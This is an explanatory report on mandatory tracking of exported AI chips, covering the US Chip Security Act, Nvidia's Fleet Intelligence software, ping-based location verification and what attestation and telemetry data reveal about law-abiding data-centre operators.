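# Privacy, sovereignty and abuse risks of mandatory AI chip tracking

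## What is mandatory chip tracking, and who is subject to it?

Chip tracking means recording where each AI chip is and who holds it after its maker has sold it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. Tracking is mandatory if owners who refuse it break the law or lose access to the chips. In 2026 this became a real prospect for many owners outside the United States. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require security checks on exported AI chips. On 30 November Nvidia, the dominant designer of such chips, announced that it would require some foreign customers to run its monitoring software. Owners who have never smuggled chips would face the same checks as smugglers, so the risks to owners are a separate question from how well the checks catch smuggling.

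Chip tracking is meant to counter smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has to trace chips that firms in third countries buy legally and then ship on. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats this diversion as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, though that number is uncertain given CSET's caution. BIS has few people to investigate, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown as almost impossible with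 the agency's present resources. Location checks could let BIS do part of this work remotely.

### Keys, attestations, registries and telemetry

A tracking system must first be able to tell chips apart, usually by means of a device key, a secret key unique to each chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, which is a statement about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or its state. A verifier sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its device key, and the verifier checks the signature against the matching public key. Because the number is different each time, a recording of an earlier answer won't pass the check. This exchange identifies the chip but does not by itself show where it is.

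A registry is a database of chip identities with their holders and expected locations, which a location check needs to compare its result with. Telemetry is the operating data that a chip or server reports, such as power, temperature and utilisation. Operators collect it to keep their machines running, independently of any effort to stop smuggling. It is relevant to chip tracking because one piece of software can carry both telemetry and attestations, as Nvidia's does.

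The Chip Security Act uses "attestation" in another sense, which causes some confusion. In the Act, it means a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for, which need not involve cryptography. "Company declaration" is a less ambiguous term for this.

### What a ping can prove

Ping-based location verification limits a chip's possible distance from trusted servers by timing signed replies. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends a challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time that has passed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and no reply can travel faster. Suppose the round trip takes 3 milliseconds. The signal has gone out and back in that time, so the one-way distance is at most

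200 km/ms × 3 ms ÷ 2 = 300 km.

A landmark server in Singapore that received such a reply could rule out the Chinese mainland, some 2,000 km away, but not Malaysia. With several servers, the verifier draws a circle around each, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

The round-trip time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance. Bends in cables, queues at routers and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the round trip, which widens the circle where the chip could be. A congested or roundabout connection may therefore leave the system unable to confirm that an honest owner's chip is outside China, though it will not show that the chip is in China. CSIS adds that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that large operators rarely run every chip they own, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that it has been diverted.

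CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip, which an operator may be renting to a customer on another continent.

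Location verification requires little new equipment. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the physical means of communication, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. CSIS estimates that the update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and favours pings backed by physical inspections to follow up the leads they produce.

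### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads it, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-leads it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton's S. 1705 as its Senate companion.

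Under the original text, which the House China Select Committee published, the Secretary of Commerce would have had 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Exporters would have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had diverted or tampered with it. According to CSIS, Cotton's bill has the same 180-day deadline and a similar reporting duty.

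The House text has since moved a long way. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026, and Huizenga then offered a further revision as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The June draft, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Secretary a year. It also replaces the single demand for location verification with a menu of "chip security mechanisms":

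- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic company declarations, from a US-headquartered firm, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may choose different methods for different regions and companies. This choice matters more to an owner abroad than anything else in the bill. The bill would permit either a yearly inventory count, which exposes very little, or a chip that answers signed pings whenever it is switched on, which exposes much more.

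In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the March text with the original and regrets the slower timetable. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but quotes the committee text at length, which lets readers see what changed again between March and June.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
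|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What the chip needs | Location verification | One of several mechanisms | One of several mechanisms |
| Limit on the duty | "Feasible and appropriate" techniques | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, so far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |

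The trigger for a report also changed. In the March and June texts, a report is triggered by evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If Commerce chose pings and kept the reporting rule, a data centre with a poor connection could appear in a report to BIS without having moved any chips. The main protection against that is the time allowed for repairs, which would depend on the final rule.

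The June text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres that fall within a few export-control categories (3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, and close equivalents). It excludes ordinary central processors and network switches, and none of its requirements apply to chips inside the United States. It would also let Commerce keep a registry of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and demand the information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security. The registry is optional, but Rehman wants to make it compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty, a purpose well beyond preventing smuggling.

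Some clauses favour the chip's owner. Commerce would have to propose how the rules could work in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws. It could waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and certain other conditions held. Under another clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but the clause does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. The bill also orders a later study of stronger mechanisms.

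The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the March text, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for ten additional full-time staff at BIS and $12 million of spending from 2026 to 2031. Ten people cannot monitor the world's exported AI chips, so companies would presumably collect most of the data. CBO notes that even firms that need no export licence would have to supply information on request.

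### Whether makers can comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

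Foster's account is one side's recollection of private talks, and he is a sponsor of the bill. It is still fairly believable, because it fits with what engineers have told AI Frontiers about the firmware, and because Nvidia announced its own location requirement less than three weeks after the interview. The account doesn't establish whether the checks would work well against determined smugglers, and CSET thinks the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention.

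Foster also told the magazine about plans for stricter legislation in the new year. Owners would need a licence to *operate* an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would go well beyond tracking, because a chip with a lapsed licence would be cut off.

### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not law as of early December 2026. It would most likely become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version that the full House had passed with one that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Newsroom America reported that by mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's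 version.

On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the year-end defence package. The Chip Security Act is very probably one of them. Scott's support improves the Act's chances but does not settle its content. Huizenga's June text is an amendment as offered, so it is good evidence of what the sponsor would accept, but not of what the two chambers will agree on. A final text closer to Cotton's bill would bring back the six-month deadline and make location verification compulsory for every covered chip.

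### Fleet Intelligence: from option to requirement

While Congress negotiated, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software for data-centre GPUs in December 2025. It described the software, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". The customer installs a small program, whose code Nvidia promised to publish, and the program sends telemetry to a portal hosted by Nvidia. Nvidia described the data as read-only, meaning that the software cannot change how a GPU runs. The announcement was about uptime, energy budgets and failing parts, but Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. It would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

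By November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says in the release that customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the location check as a combination of server telemetry and communication delay.

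Nvidia did not give a start date or a list of chip models. It also did not explain what would happen to a neocloud that declined, or whether BIS would receive Fleet Intelligence data outside audits. Voltgrid News, which pointed out these gaps, also reports that Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the requirement extends to older chips, Nvidia would presumably have to rely on weaker evidence of which chip is reporting. Nvidia did not publish the total number of its GPUs in the field either, so readers cannot tell from the figure of 100,000 how much of the fleet it already sees.

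The question about BIS became slightly more pressing three days later, when Nvidia's chief executive gave written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and committed the company to "sharing information" with the US government, but did not specify which information. The promise may cover only tips about suspicious buyers, but neither the testimony nor the release gives a foreign neocloud that assurance.

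### The remote-access rule

Besides smuggling chips, Chinese developers can get around an export ban by renting chips in other countries. At the same hearing, Scott complained that they were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS had issued a rule against the practice that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, a company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing to firms in countries already barred from buying the chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees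 a higher risk of diversion there.

According to these accounts, the rule works through licences and does not itself require anyone to track chips. But compliance depends on who is using the computing, so the authorities want to know this too, and a location ping cannot show it. A neocloud could prove that every chip is still in Kuala Lumpur without revealing anything about its tenants. Pressure for information about customers is therefore likely to grow, along with pressure for information about chip locations. Nvidia has committed to applying the rule worldwide.

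### Law, contract and choice

So far, the tracking that foreign owners face is mostly contractual. The remote-access rule is in force, but it concerns licences. The Chip Security Act would create a legal mandate, with penalties under existing export-control law, public consultation on the rules and annual reports to Congress for several years. Nvidia's requirement has none of these. Voltgrid News interprets it as a condition of purchase, which seems right, though Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce it. A neocloud that objects can negotiate or buy from another supplier, and Nvidia can change the terms without legislative approval. Fleet Intelligence remains voluntary for other customers, including those in the United States, as far as Nvidia has announced.

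Voluntary tracking could become compulsory in practice without a new rule. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois hardware firm with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening. His firm would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. No law requires that promise, but if licensing officers came to expect it, applicants without the software would be at a disadvantage.

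Critics fear that such arrangements would create three powers, the first of which is surveillance. Regular reports from inside a foreign data centre could reveal much more than a chip's location to Nvidia, the US government or a thief. According to CSIS, critics worry that chips which "call home" give attackers an opening for surveillance or sabotage.

Another fear is that the chips could be disabled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chip could be used to track users' locations or be shut off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, responds to the same fear on its page *The Chip Security Act* by pointing to the bill's clause on kill switches.

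The commercial power that tracking could give a chip seller over its customers has received less attention, although Nvidia's requirement makes it the most immediate concern. Nvidia would both sell the chips and hold live records of how customers use them, and it decides who counts as a partner. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers of any ping-based system to avoid conflicts of interest, but Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself.

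## What do location and identity checks reveal about a law-abiding operator?

A single location check reveals only that a chip of a known model replied at a certain time from somewhere within a few dozen miles. But each chip has a permanent identifier, so if the verifier keeps the results, they form a record of which chips an operator owns, where they are and roughly when they changed hands. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use, also reveals dozens of details unrelated to location.

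### One check, from challenge to record

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference page for developers, lists what an identity check returns. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes what a regulator could learn from timed location checks. The check below combines the two for a chip in a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia.

An operator starts revealing information before the chip has signed anything. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the manual for its Fleet Intelligence program, the program on the server stores an Nvidia address from which it fetches fresh random numbers. When the program connects, Nvidia can see the data centre's public IP address and the time. Internet providers along the route can see both, as well as the destination. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but regular connections to an attestation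 service are a fair sign that a building holds AI chips.

The chip then signs the random number together with measurements of its firmware. It sends the result with a certificate chain, a series of signed certificates that connects its device key to Nvidia's root key. Because the device key is unique to the chip, the certificate would identify the chip even if the serial number were deleted from the reply.

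Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values. Its full result contains a device identifier, the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, the status and expiry date of each certificate, and whether secure start-up and debugging are on. An optional field lists the physical connections between GPUs and the switches that join them, which would help show which chips work together. The verifier also queries a revocation service to check that the certificates are still valid, so whoever runs that service can see which certificates are being checked and when.

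An operator that wants to avoid Nvidia gains little by using another verifier. Intel offers one, Trust Authority, but according to Intel's documentation, it forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and relies on Nvidia's answer.

*5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a different kind of location check, points out that Nvidia's attestation doesn't include the chip's location. The check therefore has to estimate it from timing. Suppose a signal takes 1 millisecond to travel from a landmark server in Singapore to the chip and back, 4 milliseconds from one in Kuala Lumpur and 18 from one in Bangkok. The chip is then at most 100 km from Singapore, 400 km from Kuala Lumpur and 1,800 km from Bangkok. An export official learns that the chip isn't in China, although it could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

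The official needs only that answer, but the verifier has three distances and may keep them. IAPS suggests using them to spot changes in a chip's usual delay. If the delay suddenly grows or shrinks, somebody may have moved the chip, or the data centre may just have changed its internet connection. IAPS also notes that landmark servers typically belong to cloud providers or large telecommunications firms, so a neocloud's replies could end up on a competitor's machines.

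Finally, the verifier looks up the identifier in the registry, which links an otherwise meaningless string of characters to a company. IAPS expects a registry to hold each chip's identifier, the company that bought it, the country or site where it is in use and "other relevant meta-data".

| Information | Who can see it | Does a location check need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply to a fresh random number | Verifier | Yes |
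| Proof that the key belongs to a genuine chip | Verifier | Yes |
| Permanent chip identifier | Verifier and registry | Only to match the chip with its registry entry |
| Firmware version | Verifier | Indirectly, to judge whether the signature is trustworthy |
| Driver version and switch connections | Verifier | No |
| Public IP address | Verifier, landmark servers and internet providers | To deliver messages, but nobody has to store it |
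| Distance from each landmark server | Landmark servers and verifier | During the calculation only |
| Name of the holder | Registry | To follow up a failed check |
| Street address of the site | Registry | No, if the question is which country the chip is in |

*5G CATS* describes the output of landmark schemes and of Nvidia's service as "just a report" of whether a chip is inside or outside its permitted region. That fairly describes what a regulator needs, but Nvidia receives much more information in the process.

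### From a 20-mile circle to a building

Supporters of location checks emphasise how coarse they are. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and the CAIS Action Fund uses about 50 miles. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore, so timing alone could not pick out one of the city's many data centres. The same circle would be enough to identify a rural data centre if it were the only large one in the district.

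A location check places a chip only within a circle, but the IP address can remove the privacy this offers. Public records show which organisation holds a block of addresses, and if an operator uses one block at one site, the address more or less identifies the site. Addresses can be registered at a head office far from the machines, so an IP address is poor evidence against a smuggler, but it is often good enough to find an honest company that has no reason to hide.

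Some engineers in the industry see location checks as a real risk to operators. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that locating machines by IP address can "significantly compromise infrastructure security and privacy". They work at JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefónica, Oracle and Aryaka. Their paper is an informational draft with no authority as a standard, but these companies run or supply large data centres and have no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

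A registry entry may locate an operator more exactly than ping timing or an IP address, because it can contain the street address. A tracking system's precision therefore depends less on ping timing than on administrative choices about whether the verifier discards IP addresses and whether the registry records a country or a building.

### How single checks become a history

Linkability is the ability to tell that two reports came from the same chip. A permanent identifier makes this easy. For example, a chip might first report in March from a company in Singapore and then report daily until 2 August. It then stops reporting for nine days and resumes from an address in Jakarta, with a new holder in the registry. Anyone with the records can see that the Singapore company sold the chip and date the sale to within about a week.

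Other patterns are just as easy to interpret. If 400 chips at one site stop responding in the same minute and resume three hours later, the site probably had an outage. If one identifier disappears and a new one replaces it in the same server, a chip has probably failed. A batch of new identifiers at an existing site means the operator is expanding, perhaps before it has told its investors.

Linkability can't simply be removed, because it is part of how tracking catches smugglers. IAPS lists finding relocated chips, and chips that have stopped reporting, among the main uses of location verification. Both require somebody to recognise a chip from one check to the next. But the landmark servers don't need that ability, and not all of the verifier's staff need it. Some protocols could hide a chip's identity from most of the parties involved.

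Replacing serial numbers with random codes would only partly protect an operator's privacy. If a chip's code never changes, one invoice or leaked registry entry is enough to link a company's name to all of the chip's past and future records. A chip may also be recognisable by its physical characteristics. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying rented GPUs by a physical fingerprint, combined with a limit on distance, instead of a cryptographic key. This method gives weaker guarantees than a device key and needs a cooperative host, so it could not be used to track unwilling owners. But it suggests that deleting serial numbers would not fully prevent a chip's records from being linked.

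IAPS says the mechanisms it discusses "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring" because they let owners make verifiable claims about their own chips. This argument is reasonable for an owner who chooses to make a one-time claim, but it is hard to reconcile with some of the uses in the same paper, such as finding a chip without knowing beforehand where it might be and detecting large clusters within a region.

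### What 16,384 identifiers disclose

Suppose that a neocloud has 16,384 H100-class GPUs at one site, in 2,048 servers of eight, and that each GPU passes one identity check a day. The verifier needn't ask about the size of the fleet, because it can count the identifiers. It also knows the model, since the hardware model is part of the attestation result. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the site's peak capacity is

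16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

That number gives an upper limit on the computing that the operator or its customers can do. If training runs achieve 40% of the peak, a common rule of thumb, the site could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A competitor could use this to estimate the largest model the site could train in a quarter, and a foreign government could use it to rank the country's computing capacity.

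Regulators have sought this kind of capacity figure for its own sake. IAPS cites an October 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The site in the example has about a sixth of that capacity. A verifier with a complete set of identifiers could tell when a site crossed such a threshold, even if the operator hadn't reported it.

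For this estimate, the verifier needs evidence besides timing that all the chips are in one place, such as a shared IP address or the registry. Chips that are switched off or in storage don't reply, so the count is a minimum. The capacity figure covers what the chips could do, which may be far from what they are doing, and inferring the actual workload takes telemetry.

How much the checks reveal also depends on how often they run. Nvidia runs the integrity checks in Fleet Intelligence daily or on demand. Checking each chip once a day would generate nearly six million results a year at the site, enough to follow every expansion, repair and outage. Yearly checks would still disclose the size of the fleet, but very little about its day-to-day operation.

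### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent is a program that runs on the customer's servers. The company's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects and gives a reason for each item. The data consists of metadata about the machine, which the agent collects once and again when something changes, and telemetry, which it collects continually. The metadata has 45 fields, 14 of which describe disks.

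| What the agent collects | Does location verification need it? |
|---|---|
| GPU serial number; GPU identifier | One of them, to find the registry entry |
| GPU product name | Useful for confirming that the model matches the licence |
| GPU firmware version | Only to judge the signed reply |
| Public IP address | The connection exposes it anyway; no need to record it |
| GPU maker, design generation and memory size; bus, board and device numbers; driver and CUDA software versions | No |
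| Node identifier; machine identifier that survives reboots; hostname; time of last boot | No |
| Private IP address; name, IP address and hardware (MAC) address of network interfaces | No |
| Versions of the operating system, kernel, container software and agent | No |
| Central processor's maker, type and number of cores; total memory | No |
| Disks: size, space used, maker, model, serial number, partitions and other fields | No |
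| Temperatures, clock speeds, power draw, power limits, energy used and throttling | No |
| GPU utilisation, with separate readings for different number formats; memory use; video encoding and decoding | No |
| Volume of data moving between GPUs and between a GPU and its server | No |
| Memory, driver and connection errors, with any repairs | No |

Most of the list makes sense for the purpose Nvidia originally advertised. An engineer diagnosing a server that keeps crashing would want its temperature, error counts and software versions, and might want to know that its disk is full. Nvidia says it collects a GPU's serial number for warranty and inventory work, and the public IP address for auditing and tracing outside access. Nvidia doesn't mention export control in any of its reasons for collecting the metadata. The problem for a neocloud is that Nvidia now requires a maintenance tool for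 a different purpose, and the tool still collects fields that only maintenance needs.

The metadata includes no coordinates or street address. An operator can group machines at the same physical or cloud location into a "compute zone", but the zone is an optional label that the operator types in and can change. The label helps an honest operator organise its dashboard, but it would not prove anything to an auditor. If the operator names a zone after a building, the label can reveal more than timing does. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that location information was visible in the dashboard images Nvidia released with its first announcement. An operator would want to know whether that information came from a label, an IP address or a timed reply, because these sources differ greatly in precision and in value as evidence.

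Three features of the design limit the exposure. The agent is read-only, which protects an operator against interference but does not reduce what the agent sends.

Nvidia has also published the agent's code under an open licence, and an operator can write sample output to a local file and inspect it before connecting. This is a valuable protection that many monitoring products lack. But it covers only the program on the operator's side, so the operator can't learn from it how long Nvidia keeps the data, which employees can search it or what Nvidia combines it with. The package descriptions in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* refer to "centralized monitoring and long-term storage" without giving a period. Nvidia also plans to gather what it calls anonymous signals about faults across all its customers, to train models that predict failures.

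The offline mode writes data to files for a set time instead of sending them to Nvidia. It suits sites without an internet connection and lets the operator review everything before sharing it. But it can't support a ping-based check, which needs a live response to a timed challenge. The manual also describes an option to turn off individual components and a command to leave the service, which deletes the stored credentials and stops exporting data. Nvidia did not say in its November announcement whether a neocloud that used either one would still meet the requirement.

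### Who is exposed

Neoclouds are the most directly exposed, because the requirement applies to them and their hardware is most of their business. A competitor, a lender or a large customer negotiating a price would like to know how many chips a neocloud has, how fast its fleet is growing and what share of it is idle. Nvidia's resellers and lawful customers have publicly disclosed little of this information.

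Their tenants are exposed too, although many have no contract with Nvidia. If one AI developer rents a whole cluster, a verifier that knows who the tenant is could measure that developer's capacity by counting identifiers. Nvidia may soon know who the tenants are at many sites. In *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in *The Information* that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published such a requirement, so this rests on one outlet's reporting. If the report is right, Nvidia could link much of the telemetry to named customers.

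The remote-access rule gives neoclouds a reason to keep such lists anyway. According to Faisal, its licence threshold is 12 million points of processing performance supplied to firms headquartered in China. BIS normally calculates a chip's points by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the rule uses the same points, an H100 scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A medium-sized neocloud could reach it with a few customers.

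A tenant can also expose information about the operator. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants as well as owners. Unless the rental contract forbids it, a tenant with full control of a rented server could install the Fleet Intelligence agent and send Nvidia the serial numbers and network details of hardware the tenant doesn't own.

The existence of a military or intelligence data centre may be secret, in which case even a 20-mile circle reveals too much. For sites without an outside connection, the CAIS Action Fund points to the audits and company declarations that the Chip Security Act allows. These avoid a live signal, but a foreign defence ministry may object just as much to a visiting auditor. Nvidia's own requirement names neoclouds, so it appears not to cover a ministry that runs its own chips, though it would cover one that rents from a neocloud, possibly without the ministry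 knowing.

Individuals are the least affected, since few people own data-centre GPUs. For the same reason, privacy law protects operators less than they might expect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about living people, so it normally doesn't cover a list of a company's serial numbers. It does apply when an entry relates to an identifiable person. Examples are a named contact in the registry, an administrator's account, a hostname that includes an employee's name, or the IP address of a researcher who runs a server alone.

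Where the GDPR does apply, an American export rule would not count as a "legal obligation" justifying the processing, because that ground covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. The operator would need another ground, probably its legitimate interests, and a lawful way to transfer the data to the United States. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026), a review for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia among the states with new limits on the trade in location data. These consumer-privacy laws are no broader than the GDPR, because they deal with the movements of people. A company worried about its fleet of chips has to rely mainly on contracts and trade-secret law.

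### Do operators already share more than this?

The CAIS Action Fund considers the privacy objection greatly exaggerated. It argues that chip operators already track the power use and temperature of each GPU, and that Nvidia promotes tools for doing so. It calls such data "far more invasive" than a chip's location to within 50 miles. If this monitoring is acceptable for profit, it argues, a location check is reasonable for national security.

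A bare location check would reveal much less than the telemetry in the table above. Nvidia or its resellers also know the model, quantity and delivery address of what they sell, and Nvidia plans to continue checking customers' sites after shipment. For an operator that already sends telemetry to Nvidia, an occasional location check would reveal almost nothing new.

An operator can track its own chips without sharing the data. Nvidia's *Architecture*, which describes how the agent works, lists remote export as optional, and the same readings can stay on a dashboard inside the operator's building. Customers have connected more than 100,000 GPUs to Fleet Intelligence, so some clearly think the service is worth sharing data for. But a mandate would mainly affect operators that haven't joined. They probably include those with the most to lose, so the customers' choice is poor evidence about them.

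Operators that volunteer also have some control over the terms. They can leave out sensitive sites, wait until a competitor has tried the service, or disconnect after a breach. A neocloud under Nvidia's requirement might lose its supply of chips if it did the same. Compulsion may still be justified, given the possible scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. But the justification has to rest on the value of catching smugglers and on evidence that the checks would catch them, not on other customers' willingness to share temperature readings.

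The CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That assurance describes a bill that relies on company reports, and it is weaker now that Huizenga's June draft allows a government registry.

The comparison also treats location and telemetry as separate, so that a government could require location data, which reveals less, and leave telemetry to the market. The Chip Security Act could work that way. Nvidia's requirement, as announced, does not, because the same tool verifies location and sends the telemetry. Unless Nvidia accepts a reduced version, a foreign neocloud can't complete the 50-mile location check without also sending the more invasive data. The argument therefore supports a narrow ping requirement fairly well but is a poor defence of compulsory Fleet Intelligence.

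## Can chip telemetry show what an operator is computing?

Telemetry can show fairly reliably what type of job a chip is running, but not what the job is about. Power, utilisation and memory readings usually distinguish training a model from serving users or idling, and readings from a whole cluster are enough to estimate the size of a training run. The readings contain no prompts, training data or model weights. These capabilities and limits matter for chip tracking because Fleet Intelligence also carries telemetry.

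### How training, serving and idling differ

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the model's weights should change, exchange the results and update the weights. In a large run every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. This cycle repeats about once a second, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

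Training software also pauses now and then to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) and 405 serving runs. Power dropped close to the GPU's baseline at each checkpoint in fine-tuning, but there were no such regular drops in continuous serving.

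When a chip serves users, its power draw depends on their requests. It processes a new prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes longer and uses less power. In *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the power draw of an H100 rose as requests arrived and fell as they finished. A chip's power trace is therefore a rough measure of customer demand until the chip reaches its power limit.

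Network traffic also differs between training and serving. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found a regular on-off pattern in traffic during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model, while *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes serving traffic as small to medium-sized messages.

| Reading | Training | Serving users | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
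| Power | High, with a dip in each step and a longer one at each checkpoint | Bursts for new prompts, lower while the chip writes answers | Low and flat |
| Utilisation | High for days or weeks | Rises and falls with demand | Near zero |
| Memory in use | Weights, plus the working data needed to change them | Weights, plus a cache for current requests | Empty, or a loaded model waiting for users |
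| Network | Large, regular bursts between chips | Smaller messages | Almost none |

### What researchers have identified from traces

Early work on classifying these traces aimed to help people run shared computers efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released labelled traces from a university cluster and tried to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job was training. Their best method identified the design correctly 93% of the time with a minute of data from the middle of a job, but 83% with the first minute, perhaps because jobs begin by loading data, which looks much the same for every model.

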